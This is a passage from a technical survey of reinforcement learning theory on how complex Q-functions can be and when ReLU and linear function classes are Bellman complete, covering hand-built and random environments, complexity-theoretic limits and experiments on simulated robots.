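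Learning doesn't require all five groups. As in the three-state example, fitted Q-iteration succeeds with the coarser grouping for $Q^*$, given enough data on every state-action pair. Chen and Jiang note that fitted Q-iteration on a grouped class is the same as value iteration with one estimated reward and one set of estimated transition probabilities per group.

### A doubling rule that makes Q* exponentially complicated

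Dong and colleagues constructed an environment with very simple rules whose optimal policy has exponentially many pieces. The state $s$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the agent starts at a random point, with every state equally likely. Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. The two actions lead to

$$2s \bmod 1 \quad\text{(action 0)}, \qquad 2s + 2^{-H} \bmod 1 \quad\text{(action 1)}$$

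where "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. For each action, the graph of the next state has at most three straight pieces. The reward is 1 if $s \ge 1/2$ and 0 otherwise, minus a fee of $2(\gamma^{H-1}-\gamma^H)$ for taking action 1.

In binary, doubling $s$ and dropping the whole-number part moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1. Action 1 also adds 1 to digit $H$ of the next state, which is the agent's only way to influence its future rewards.

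With $H=4$ and $\gamma = 0.75$, suppose the state is 0.10100 in binary. Action 0 leads to 0.0100 and action 1 to 0.0101. The extra 1 reaches the first place four steps from now, so its discounted reward is $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$. The fee for action 1 is about 0.21, so action 1 is better.

If digit $H$ of the next state would already be 1, adding another 1 turns it into 0 and carries to the left. At best, the carry moves one reward forward by a single step, which is worth $\gamma^{H-1} - \gamma^H$, half the fee. At worst, it wipes out several ones. The optimal policy is therefore to take action 1 exactly when digit $H+1$ of the current state is 0. That digit alternates over $2^{H+1}$ equal intervals, so the policy has $2^{H+1}$ pieces:

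| $\gamma$ | $H$ | Pieces in the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2,048 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about $2.5\times 10^{30}$ |

$Q^*$ itself is a fractal, with no finite number of pieces at all.

Settling for a good approximation of the optimal policy doesn't help much. Dong and colleagues prove that, for $H$ above 500, a policy that earns 92% or more of the optimal return needs at least on the order of $e^{cH}/H$ pieces, for some constant $c>0$.

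1. Divide the states into $2^H$ equal intervals. Digit $H+1$ is 0 in the left half of each interval and 1 in the right half. A policy with few pieces takes a single action throughout most intervals, so it is wrong in half of each.
2. In every second interval, a wrong action costs at least $\gamma^H - 2(\gamma^{H-1}-\gamma^H)$, which is more than 0.366. The average loss over such an interval is at least 0.183. (In the remaining intervals, a harmless carry can make the mistake cheap, so the proof ignores them.)
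3. The agent can't avoid the costly intervals. Doubling keeps the distribution of states nearly uniform when the policy has few pieces, so over the first $10H$ steps the agent is in a costly interval at least 49% of the time.
4. The average loss per step is therefore about 0.089, which adds up to at least $0.088/(1-\gamma)$. Since no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, the return is below 92% of the optimum.

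The factor-of-two bound implies that a Q-function whose greedy policy reaches 92% also needs exponentially many pieces. A two-layer network must therefore be exponentially wide, and a width polynomial in $H$ is too small for any fixed number of layers. The same limits apply to complete classes, because they contain functions close enough to $Q^*$ to have near-optimal greedy policies. The zero-function test shows only that the network must represent a reward with a single jump.

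The limit does not apply to networks whose depth grows with $H$. Dong and colleagues observe that a network with $H$ layers can imitate repeated Bellman updates and so represent the Q-function, but they found such a network hard to train when they tried it on a small environment.

### Randomly generated rules

Dong and colleagues constructed the doubling rule deliberately, so they also checked how often random rules have similar effects. They generated environments with one-dimensional states, two actions, a horizon of 10 and a reward equal to $s$. The transition rule for each action had at most four straight pieces. A computer can find $Q^*$ exactly in such environments by tracking every bend through the ten updates.

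Among 1,000 environments with fully random rules, 8.6% had an optimal policy with more than 100 pieces. Among environments from a second generator, designed to make the rules fluctuate more, 68.7% had an optimal policy with more than 1,000 pieces. Complicated optimal policies therefore occur in randomly generated environments as well as hand-made ones.

Dong and colleagues then trained deep Q-learning on an environment from the second generator, whose optimal policy has 765 pieces and whose $Q^*$ has about 40,000. Even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million episodes, a two-layer network didn't come close to the optimal return. They attribute this to a lack of capacity.

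The piece counts only partly support that explanation. A two-layer network of this width can't represent $Q^*$ exactly, because its graph has at most 16,385 pieces for each action, fewer than $Q^*$ has. But about 765 neurons are enough to represent a function whose greedy policy is optimal. This function can be zero for action 0 and a zigzag for action 1 that changes sign wherever the best action changes. The trained network had more than twenty times as many neurons. Deep Q-learning tries to learn the values in $Q^*$, not just their order, so it may need more capacity than the policy does. However, the experiment can't rule out that gradient descent failed to find a good function that the network could represent.

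An agent that plans ahead can act well with a simpler Q-function. In the doubling environment, if the agent plans $k$ steps with a correct model and uses a Q-function only for what follows, $2^{H-k+1}$ pieces are enough for optimal behaviour. In the random environment, planning three steps ahead with a learned model brought the deep Q-learning agent close to the optimal return.

### Parity is hard for logic gates but not for ReLU networks

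The number of straight pieces is a natural measure of complexity when states lie on a line, but not when they are made of many bits. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) instead measure complexity by the size of a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

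In the parity environment, the state is a string of $n$ bits. Each action flips the bits at two chosen positions, or changes nothing if the two positions are the same. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step in which all bits are zero, and an episode lasts $n$ steps. A circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute both the reward and the next state.

Each flip of two bits changes the number of ones by $-2$, 0 or 2, so the agent can reach the all-zero string only if that number starts out even. With $n=4$, the string 1100 takes one move to clear and has value 3, the string 1111 takes two moves and has value 2, and 1000 has value 0. The optimal value of a string therefore determines whether its number of ones is even. Constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can't compute this parity, by a 1984 theorem of Furst, Saxe and Sipser, so they can't compute $Q^*$ either. They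 can compute the optimal policy, which is to flip the first two ones.

ReLU networks mostly avoid this difficulty because each neuron can sum all its inputs. The optimal value depends only on the number of ones, $N$, and equals $n - N/2$ if $N$ is even and 0 if $N$ is odd. A two-layer network therefore needs at most $n+1$ neurons to match the optimal value at each of the $n+1$ possible values of $N$. After flipping a fixed pair of positions, the number of ones is still a linear function of the original bits, so about $n$ neurons per action are enough for $Q^*$.

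Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a much broader family, the majority environments, in which the agent moves a pointer along $n$ bits and can flip the bit at the pointer to match a target pattern. When the pointer is at its starting position, the optimal value is $n+1$ minus the number of mismatched bits. The leading binary digit of the number of mismatches shows whether most bits are mismatched, which constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can't determine either. But a network that outputs the value as an ordinary number needs no hidden neurons for these states, because the number of mismatches is a linear function of the bits.

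Feng and Zhong show that constant-depth networks of polynomial size can represent the rewards, transitions, optimal policy and $Q^*$ of the whole majority family. A gap for neural networks therefore requires a harder problem than parity or majority.

### Environments built from 3-SAT and circuit evaluation

Feng and Zhong take their harder problems from complexity theory. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Checking one assignment is easy, but $n$ variables have $2^n$ possible assignments.

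In the 3-SAT environment, the state contains a formula with $n$ clauses, the current assignment and a step counter. At the first step the agent either gives up, which guarantees a reward of 0.5 at the end, or tries to satisfy the formula. If it tries, it sets the variables one at a time and receives 1 at the end if the assignment satisfies it and 0 otherwise. The reward and the transitions are simple, since they only require checking one assignment and changing one bit.

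The right first action depends on whether the formula has a solution. Trying to solve it is worth 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so computing either the optimal policy or $Q^*$ solves 3-SAT. Both are hard to represent because the formula is part of the state, so one network has to handle all formulas of a given size. The hard functions are those for the early steps; with one step left, the optimal Q-function is just the reward.

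The second environment separates the difficulty of representing the optimal policy from that of representing $Q^*$. The state contains a Boolean circuit with $n$ nodes and a list of the nodes' values, all unknown at the start. Each action selects a node, and the environment fills in that node's value if the values of its inputs are known. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the output node's value is 1.

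For example, let node 1 be the constant 1, let node 2 be "not node 1" and let the output be "node 1 and node 2". The agent evaluates the three nodes in order, finds that the output is 0 and receives a reward of 0. If the output is "node 1 or node 2" instead, the same actions earn a reward of 1. A simple rule is optimal in both cases: evaluate the first unevaluated node whose inputs are known. But $Q^*$ at the first step has to give the circuit's output before the agent has evaluated any nodes.

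This rule is optimal if the agent receives the reward only at the last step. Under the published definition, the agent receives the reward at every step in which the output's value is 1. An agent could then get more reward by skipping nodes that don't affect the output, and the optimal policy would have to identify those nodes.

To turn these constructions into limits on networks, Feng and Zhong use three classes of yes-or-no problems:

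- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- **TC⁰** contains those that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates.

A ReLU network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided it stores each number with on the order of $\log n$ bits. The 3-SAT problem is among the hardest in NP, and evaluating a circuit is among the hardest in P. This gives two conditional results for such networks:

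| Environment | Reward and transitions | Optimal policy | $Q^*$ | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | representable | not representable | not representable | TC⁰ ≠ NP |
| Circuit evaluation | representable | representable | not representable | TC⁰ ≠ P |

Feng and Zhong treat both assumptions as unproved but widely believed. The assumption about P is stronger because every problem in P is also in NP, so a proof that TC⁰ ≠ P would also show that TC⁰ ≠ NP. The same limits hold for transformers with a fixed number of layers. A network whose depth grows with $n$ can evaluate the circuit node by node, so the result for circuit evaluation applies only to shallow networks.

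### Measurements on simulated robots

These constructions show only what is possible. To find out what is typical, two groups, Zhu and colleagues and Feng and Zhong, measured how well small networks fit each function in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to control simple robots. Each group trained an agent, recorded its experience and then fitted networks of the same size to each function.

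| | Zhu and colleagues | Feng and Zhong |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, InvertedPendulum, Walker2d | Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, InvertedPendulum |
| Algorithm that trained the agent | Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) | TD3 |
| Fitted networks | 1 to 3 hidden layers, 16 to 128 neurons each | 2 or 3 layers, 16 or 32 neurons each |
| Error measure | mean squared error divided by the function's mean square | root-mean-square error divided by the function's standard deviation |
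| Largest error | $Q^*$ | $Q^*$, then the policy |
| Smaller errors | reward and transitions | reward and transitions |

The order was the same in every task each group tested. Feng and Zhong also varied the amount of data from 30,000 to 300,000 samples, and the order did not change. Their error measure is easier to interpret, because a network that always predicts the average has an error of 1. Under the measure that Zhu and colleagues use, the same prediction looks accurate if the average is large. For Q-values with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, its error is only about 0.01.

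The main weakness of Feng and Zhong's experiments is that nobody knows the true $Q^*$ or optimal policy for these tasks, so they use a trained TD3 agent's policy and value estimates instead. Both come from networks with 256 neurons per layer, and any irregularities left over from training make both harder to fit. The rewards and transitions come directly from the simulator and have no such errors. This difference could produce part of the gap.

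Zhu and colleagues partly address the problem by replacing the SAC agent's value estimates with returns from simulated episodes, averaged over three runs per state. $Q^*$ remained the hardest function to fit. This check removes the value network's errors, but it still measures the returns of a trained policy, not an optimal one. If the agent's policy is stochastic, an average of three runs also contains noise that no network can predict.

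A large fitting error also doesn't prove that the architecture is too small, because after a limited number of gradient steps a network may still be far from the best function it could represent. Dong and colleagues found no realistic task whose $Q^*$ a sufficiently large network couldn't represent. On several robot tasks, including reorienting a cube in a hand, SAC reached the best known performance with enough data.

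These results suggest that a reward much more complicated than $Q^*$, as in LinearQ, is uncommon in robot control. They don't show that a small network is enough for completeness there, since neither group measured how well a network fits the Bellman updates of other functions it can represent.

### No order holds for every environment

The rule that the reward and transitions are simpler than $Q^*$ can fail even when the reward is simple. Feng and Zhong themselves note that if the transitions are complicated and every reward is zero, $Q^*$ is zero and any policy is optimal, though they regard such environments as pathological. Dong and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which part of the state changes in a complicated way but does not affect the reward. For a robot with a camera, this could be leaves moving in the background.

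To be Bellman complete, a network with free weights must be able to represent the reward and approximate $Q^*$ arbitrarily closely, so it needs at least the capacity required for the harder of the two. Complicated transitions can raise the requirement further, as in the version of LinearQ without rewards. A simple optimal policy doesn't lower the requirement. In the circuit-evaluation environment, a shallow network of polynomial width can represent both the reward and the optimal policy, but if TC⁰ ≠ P, no such network with log-precision numbers can be Bellman complete.

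## How functions grow under repeated Bellman updates, and what keeps them small

Simple transition rules can produce a very complicated $Q^*$ because their effects build up over many steps, as in Dong and colleagues' doubling environment. Each Bellman update adds one step. When the state is a real number and every function is piecewise linear, we can count the bends that each part of the update adds.

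### The parts of an update

To compute $(Bf)(s,a)$, we take the maximum of $f$ over actions at each possible next state, average these maxima, multiply by $\gamma$ and add the reward.

Suppose there are two actions, and the graphs of $f$ for these actions have $P$ bends in total. As in the bound on the greedy policy, the graphs cross at most once between neighbouring bends. Their maximum can bend only at the $P$ old bends and at up to $P+1$ crossings, so it has at most $2P+1$ bends. For example, the maximum of two straight lines that cross has one bend.

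Let $V$ be this maximum, with $p$ straight pieces, and let the next state be $h(s)$, where $h$ has $q$ pieces. Along one piece of $h$, the next state moves steadily in one direction or stays constant as $s$ increases, so it passes through each piece of $V$ at most once. Therefore $V(h(s))$ has at most $pq$ pieces.

If the next state is drawn at random from $K$ possibilities, the average can bend wherever any of the $K$ composed functions does, so it can have $K$ times as many bends as one of them. If the next state varies continuously, the average becomes smoother but is usually no longer piecewise linear. Adding the reward adds at most the reward's own bends, and multiplying by $\gamma$ changes none.

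A two-layer network needs a neuron for every bend, so its width must grow as fast as these products. A deep network can evaluate $V(h(s))$ by placing the layers for $V$ after those for $h$. It can compute a maximum with one more layer, since $\max(x,y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$.

### One more bend per update, or twice as many pieces

Two environments with a single action show how different the growth can be. In the halving environment, the state is any non-negative number, the next state is $s/2$ and the reward is $\min(s,1)$. After $n$ updates from zero, the function is

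$$f_n(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k \min\!\big(s/2^k,\,1\big)$$

It bends at $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^{n-1}$. Each term needs one neuron, because $\min(s/2^k,1) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s/2^k)$.

In the folding environment, the state lies between 0 and 1, the reward is $s$ and the next state is $T(s)$, the tent function that Telgarsky uses to build zigzags. Now

$$f_n(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k\, T^k(s)$$

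where $T^k$ means applying $T$ $k$ times. Each application doubles the number of teeth. Wherever one term has a peak, the next has a valley whose change in slope is $2\gamma$ times as large, so for $\gamma > 1/2$ the bends never cancel.

| Updates from zero | Pieces, halving | Pieces, folding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 512 |
| 20 | 21 | 524,288 |

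Any fixed ReLU architecture, however deep, can produce only a bounded number of pieces. By the zero-function test, a complete class must contain every $f_n$, and in both environments the number of pieces in $f_n$ grows without limit, so no fixed-size ReLU network is Bellman complete in either one. In LinearQ, a wide enough layer was complete because there were finitely many states.

### Discounting limits how many updates matter

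Each new term in these sums is smaller than the last. With rewards between 0 and 1, $f_n$ differs from $Q^*$ by at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, so an error of at most $\varepsilon$ takes

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}}{\log\frac{1}{\gamma}}$$

updates. For a fixed $\gamma$ this grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\log(1/\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.01 takes 66 updates, and each further factor of ten in accuracy takes about 22 more. When the updates come from data, Fan and colleagues show that a number of rounds of order $\log n/\log(1/\gamma)$, where $n$ is now the number of samples per round, makes this error smaller than the statistical error.

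In the halving environment, 66 updates need only 66 neurons. In the folding environment, $f_{66}$ has $2^{65}$ pieces, and a two-layer network needs many neurons even to approximate $Q^*$ closely. At three neighbouring multiples of $1/2^m$ with an odd multiple in the middle, the terms of $Q^*$ before $\gamma^m T^m$ lie on a straight line, $T^m$ takes the values 0, 1 and 0, and all later terms are zero, so the second difference of $Q^*$ is $-2\gamma^m$. Any function that differs from $Q^*$ by less than $\gamma^m/2$ everywhere must also have a negative second difference there, so it must bend between the outer points. There are $2^{m-1}$ such triples, and they overlap only at their end points, so the network needs at least $2^{m-1}$ neurons.

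A deep network can instead fold the state repeatedly, as the environment does. Each layer uses two neurons for the fold and one for the running total. The table gives how many neurons are needed for an error of at most 0.01.

| $\gamma$ | Updates | Halving, two-layer: enough | Folding, two-layer: at least | Folding, deep: enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 21 | 21 | 4,096 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 66 | $7\times 10^{10}$ | 195 |
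| 0.99 | 917 | 917 | $6\times 10^{116}$ | 2,748 |

For a fixed $\gamma$, the two-layer width in the folding environment grows polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, with exponent $\log 2/\log(1/\gamma)$. This exponent rises from about 6.6 at $\gamma = 0.9$ to about 69 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Discounting also makes it possible to build a nearly complete class. Start with any set $G$ of functions that are within $D$ of $Q^*$, and add the first $n$ updates of each. Only the update of a function $B^n g$ can now fall outside the class, and it isn't far from $B^n g$ itself:

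$$\|B^{n+1}g - B^n g\|_\infty \ \le\ \gamma^n\,\|Bg-g\|_\infty \ \le\ \gamma^n(1+\gamma)D$$

The inherent Bellman error is therefore at most $\gamma^n(1+\gamma)D$. If $G$ is finite, the class grows by a factor of at most $n+1$, which adds at most $\ln(n+1)$ to the term $\ln|F|$ in Chen and Jiang's data requirement. But as with the hand-picked classes for LinearQ, constructing this class requires knowing the environment, and a network with free weights would also represent many functions outside it.

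### Linear MDPs

Exact completeness at a fixed size is possible if the update simplifies whatever function it receives. Linear MDPs have this property. Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks*, give the definition: there are $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ such that

$$r(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta\rangle, \qquad P(s'\mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \lambda(s')\rangle$$

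where the angle brackets denote a weighted sum of the features. Writing $V_f(s') = \max_{a'} f(s',a')$, the proof of completeness takes two lines:

$$\begin{aligned}(Bf)(s,a) &= \langle\phi(s,a),\theta\rangle + \gamma\int \langle\phi(s,a),\lambda(s')\rangle\, V_f(s')\,ds' \\ &= \Big\langle \phi(s,a),\ \theta+\gamma\int\lambda(s')\,V_f(s')\,ds'\Big\rangle\end{aligned}$$

However complicated $f$ is, it affects the result only through the $d$ numbers in the integral.

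For example, keep the reward $s$ from the folding environment but change the transitions. With probability $s$ the next state is a random point in the upper half of the interval, and otherwise it is a random point in the lower half. The features are $s$ and $1-s$. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the averages of $V_f$ over the lower and upper halves, the update is

$$(Bf)(s) = s+\gamma\big[(1-s)\,m_1 + s\,m_2\big]$$

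This is a straight line even if $f$ has a million teeth. At $\gamma=0.9$, $Q^*$ is about $4.09+1.82s$.

The result also applies to networks that must learn the features. If some setting of the hidden weights lets the output layer form all $d$ features, the network can represent the Bellman update of every function, including those it produces with other hidden weights. The network is therefore complete, and it stays complete when widened. In the example, a two-layer network with one neuron is enough.

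Deterministic environments rarely have a small set of such features. In a linear MDP, the table of transition probabilities has rank at most $d$, while deterministic transitions with $N$ different next states give a table of rank $N$. LinearQ has $3u+2$ different next states, so treating it as a linear MDP takes at least $3u+2$ features, nearly one per state.

### Features closed only under their own updates

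Linear Bellman completeness is a weaker condition because it requires the update of $f$ to be linear in the features only when $f$ itself is. Jamieson shows that, under this condition and with a simulator that can start from any state and action, the number of samples needed is polynomial in $d$ and $H$ and independent of the number of states.

*Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) points out that the condition covers linear MDPs and also linear quadratic regulators, a standard model in control engineering, if one restricts the functions to a convex subset. A one-dimensional regulator shows why. Let the next state be $s+a$ and the reward $-s^2-a^2$, where both $s$ and $a$ can be any real number. Take a concave function

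$$f(s,a) = -(xs^2+2ysa+za^2), \qquad z>0$$

Its maximum over actions is $-ps^2$, with $p = x-y^2/z$. The update is

$$(Bf)(s,a) = -s^2-a^2-\gamma p\,(s+a)^2$$

which is again concave and a weighted sum of $s^2$, $sa$ and $a^2$. Three features are therefore enough for a deterministic environment with infinitely many states. The restriction to concave functions matters because if $z$ is negative, the maximum over actions is infinite.

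Exploration can easily break this kind of closure. Algorithms that explore often add a bonus to the predicted value of state-action pairs they have rarely tried. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) explains that the standard bonuses are quadratic in the features, so the update of a function with such a bonus may not be linear. In a linear MDP it would be, because every function has a linear update. The same paper explains that linear Bellman completeness is enough for learning from few samples when the data is sufficiently varied, but that finding a computationally efficient algorithm that also explores appears much harder.

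### Noise in the transitions smooths the target

Most continuous environments have no exact finite set of features, but random transitions can still make updates easy to approximate. Suppose the next state has a probability density $P(s'\mid s,a)$. Fan and colleagues write the update as an integral:

$$(Bf)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\int V_f(s')\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,ds'$$

Differentiating with respect to $s$ affects only $r$ and $P$, because $V_f$ depends on $s'$ alone. The update is therefore as smooth as the reward and the transition density, even if $f$ is jagged. If $H$ bounds the derivatives of $r$ and $P$, and $|f|$ never exceeds $V_{\max}$, then $H(1+V_{\max})$ bounds the derivatives of the update.

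If $V_f$ contains a sine wave of period $\tau$ and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging over the noise multiplies the wave's height by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\tau^2}$. When $\sigma$ is half of $\tau$, only 0.7% of the height remains. In a noisy version of the folding environment, each update would still halve the period of the waves, but the next round of averaging would flatten the narrowest ones. The number of teeth would stop doubling once their width was roughly $\sigma$.

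If the Bellman updates of all bounded functions lie in one fixed set of smooth functions, a larger network can only approximate that set more closely. This avoids the usual drawback of completeness, that adding functions also adds new updates to represent.

The published width and depth rates rely on closure assumptions of different strength. In the table, $n$ is the number of transitions, $T$ is the number of episodes, and $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is the degree of smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. Hölder spaces contain functions that are equally smooth everywhere, while Besov spaces also allow spikes. The Barron space contains averages of ReLU neurons with bounded weights. The table omits constants and some logarithmic factors.

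| Analysis | The assumption covers updates of | They must lie in | Network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | networks in the class | compositions of Hölder functions | $n^{r/(2\beta+r)}$ non-zero weights for $\beta$-smooth updates of $r$-dimensional states |
| Nguyen-Tang and colleagues | networks in the class | a Besov ball | width $n^{2/5}$, depth $\log n$ |
| Liu, Viano and Cevher (2022), in *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ϵ-Greedy Exploration* | all functions with values from 0 to $H$ | a Besov ball | width $T^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$, depth $\log T$ |
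| The same paper, two-layer networks | all functions with values from 0 to $H$ | a Barron ball | width $\sqrt{T}$ |

None of these networks is exactly complete. They grow with the data so that the approximation error falls along with the statistical error.

In Fan and colleagues' formulas, both the network size and the error grow with the dimension of the state. With $\beta=2$ and a million samples, a four-dimensional state gives about 1,000 non-zero weights and an error of order 0.03, while a 40-dimensional state gives about 285,000 weights and an error of order 0.5. If every update is a sum of functions of one coordinate each, the error no longer depends explicitly on the dimension and falls to about 0.004.

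Nguyen-Tang and colleagues' width of $n^{2/5}$ seems to avoid this problem, but their theorem requires the updates' smoothness $\alpha$ to be greater than $d/2$, where $d$ is the combined dimension of the state and action. In 100 dimensions, that means a smoothness above 50. Their general formula gives the exponent $2/5$ at $\alpha=d/2$, and smoother updates need less width.

The assumption about all bounded functions rules out deterministic transitions in most continuous environments. Without noise, $(Bf)(s,a)$ includes the term $V_f(h(s,a))$, which can be as jagged as any bounded function. Fan and colleagues argue that their own assumption can hold without noise, because ReLU networks have bounded slopes and composing them with a smooth transition keeps the slopes bounded. But their theorem treats the smoothness constants as fixed. Even with all weights at most 1, a layer with $w$ neurons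 can multiply the slope by $w$, so the constants may grow with the network.

### Assuming that a neural class is complete

Another approach is to assume exact completeness for a neural class and study how much data learning then requires. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Going Beyond Linear RL*, do this for two-layer ReLU networks with $k$ neurons on $d$ known features, where $k \le d$ and the weight matrix is well conditioned. The learner has a simulator and works backwards from the last step, recovering the weights of each Q-function from samples.

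| Transitions | Assumption | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| random | completeness | polynomial in $d$ and $k$, divided by $\varepsilon^2$ |
| random | realizability and a gap between the best and other actions | polynomial in $d$ and $k$ |
| deterministic | realizability | polynomial in $d$, exponential in $k$ |

For the first row, either Bellman completeness or policy completeness is sufficient. Policy completeness requires the class to contain the Q-function of every policy. In the deterministic case, the learner needs neither. Once it knows how to act optimally in later steps, it can run that policy and observe the exact value of $Q^*$, so it never has to fit an intermediate update.

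Completeness is hard to satisfy with networks this narrow. Suppose there is one action, the features halve at every step, and the reward is a single ReLU neuron. If $f$ has $k$ neurons whose directions differ from the reward's, then $Bf$ has $k+1$, and a network of width $k$ can't represent it. Completeness therefore fails at every width $k$ unless earlier steps use wider networks than later ones. Huang and colleagues' result gives the data requirement for environments that satisfy completeness, but such environments may be rare.

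### Approximating Q* in many dimensions

For deterministic transitions, the steepness of the functions is a useful measure of growth. Let $L_r$ be the largest slope of the reward and $L_f$ that of $f$, and let $\eta$ be the largest factor by which a transition can increase the distance between two states. Taking a maximum over actions doesn't increase the largest slope, and moving to the next state multiplies it by at most $\eta$. The largest slope of the update is therefore at most

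$$L_r + \gamma\eta L_f$$

If $\gamma\eta < 1$, repeated updates starting from zero never push the slope above $L_r/(1-\gamma\eta)$. In the folding environment $\eta = 2$, so $\gamma\eta = 1.8$ when $\gamma = 0.9$, and the slopes grow exponentially.

The same condition appears in a theorem by Jentzen, Kleinberg and Kruse (2025), in *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes*. It concerns a family of environments with states of every dimension $d$, and it assumes that:

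- the set of actions is finite and the same in every dimension;
- the reward has bounded slope, and its size grows at most polynomially in $d$;
- for each value of the random noise, the transition spreads states apart by a factor of at most $\eta < 1/\gamma$;
- networks of size polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ can approximate the reward and the transitions.

Then, for any distribution over states, a deep network can approximate $Q^*$ with a root-mean-square error of at most $\varepsilon$ using a number of weights polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The proof turns a sampling scheme for solving the Bellman equation into a network. This network avoids the exponential growth in $d$ of a grid, which would need $10^d$ points with ten per coordinate. However, the polynomial's exponent can depend on $\gamma$, and the folding environment shows how large such exponents can become for long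 horizons.

The theorem covers only $Q^*$, not the updates of other functions in the class, so it doesn't rule out divergence like that in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example.

The slope condition does give closure, but it requires much larger networks. If $\gamma\eta<1$, the set of all functions with slope at most $L = L_r/(1-\gamma\eta)$ is exactly closed under the update. When the state is a single number between 0 and 1, a piecewise linear function with $m$ equal pieces per action can match any of these functions to within $L/(2m)$ without exceeding the slope limit. With $L_r = 1$, $\eta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, $L$ is 10, and an error of 0.01 takes 500 pieces per action. The same grid in $d$ dimensions has on the order of $500^d$ cells. The smaller networks in Jentzen and colleagues' theorem only have to approximate $Q^*$, rather than every function in this set.

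*Universal Approximation Theorem for Deep Q-Learning via FBSDE System* (Qi, 2025) also follows the updates that lead to $Q^*$, in a continuous-time problem with a finite horizon and bounded slopes in the rewards and dynamics. Under these assumptions, the same slope limit holds for every function the updates produce from a suitable starting function. Each block of a specially designed network can then approximate one update, so more blocks correspond to more updates. Unlike an ordinary Q-network, which takes a single state and action, each block takes as input the values of a whole Q-function on a grid.

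### Learning features that are closed under the update

If no one knows a suitable set of features in advance, an algorithm can try to learn one. This is easiest when the policy is fixed and the task is only to predict its return, because the update then contains no maximum. The argument in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows what a complete linear class must satisfy. By the zero-function test, the reward is linear in the features. Subtracting it from any other update shows that the expected next value is linear too. Applying this to each feature in turn gives

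$$r(s,a) = \rho^\top\phi(s,a), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s',a')\big] = M\,\phi(s,a)$$

for some vector $\rho$ and matrix $M$, where the policy chooses $a'$. Conversely, these two equations make every update linear. *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) uses this equivalence to train a deep network whose features predict the reward and their own expected values at the next step. The method assumes that the network can represent at least one complete set of features with good coverage.

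The maximum over actions makes the problem harder for optimal control. Minimising the inherent Bellman error directly means choosing features so that even the worst function in their span has a Bellman update close to that span. *Spectral Bellman Method* (Nabati, Dai and colleagues, 2025) replaces this nested problem with an average over many randomly drawn functions.

The updated values form a table with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each function. If $d$ features are closed under the update, every column is a weighted sum of these features, so the table has rank at most $d$. Standard methods for finding the main components of a matrix can then recover the features. The algorithm alternates between improving the features and improving the weights of the updated functions, holding the other fixed each time. The paper reports better performance on Atari games, including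 some that are hard to explore, when the agent also uses the features to guide exploration. Game scores are only indirect evidence of closure, and an error that is small on average over sampled functions can still be large for some others.

The gap between average and worst-case error also limits what recent theory can prove. *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns features by breaking the transition probabilities into simpler factors. If the factors are exact, the Bellman update of every bounded function is linear in the features. But the training guarantee bounds only the average error in the transition probabilities, and the exploration algorithm needs a bound at every state and action. According to the paper, the average bound alone doesn't imply this stronger one.

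*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) studies linear MDPs with unknown features and limits on total cost. Its learned features approximate each update on the data distribution, which leaves an error at individual state-action pairs. This error can be large at some states even when its average is small, as it was at the rarely visited exits in LinearQ. Unlike sampling noise, it doesn't average out to zero over an episode, so the analysis has to bound its total separately.

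## What experiments on network size show

Incompleteness can make Q-learning fail, but so can slow training, scarce data and several other problems. These causes are hard to distinguish in experiments that vary only the width of the network.

### The LinearQ simulation

Zhou and colleagues trained Q-learning on LinearQ at ten sizes, from $u=16$ to $u=160$ in steps of 16. At each size they tried five network widths: 16, $u/2$, $u$, $2u$ and $4u$. For comparison, they trained a return-conditioned policy with 16 hidden neurons. They report how far the final return falls below the optimum after the last round of training, in the units of $k$ used earlier.

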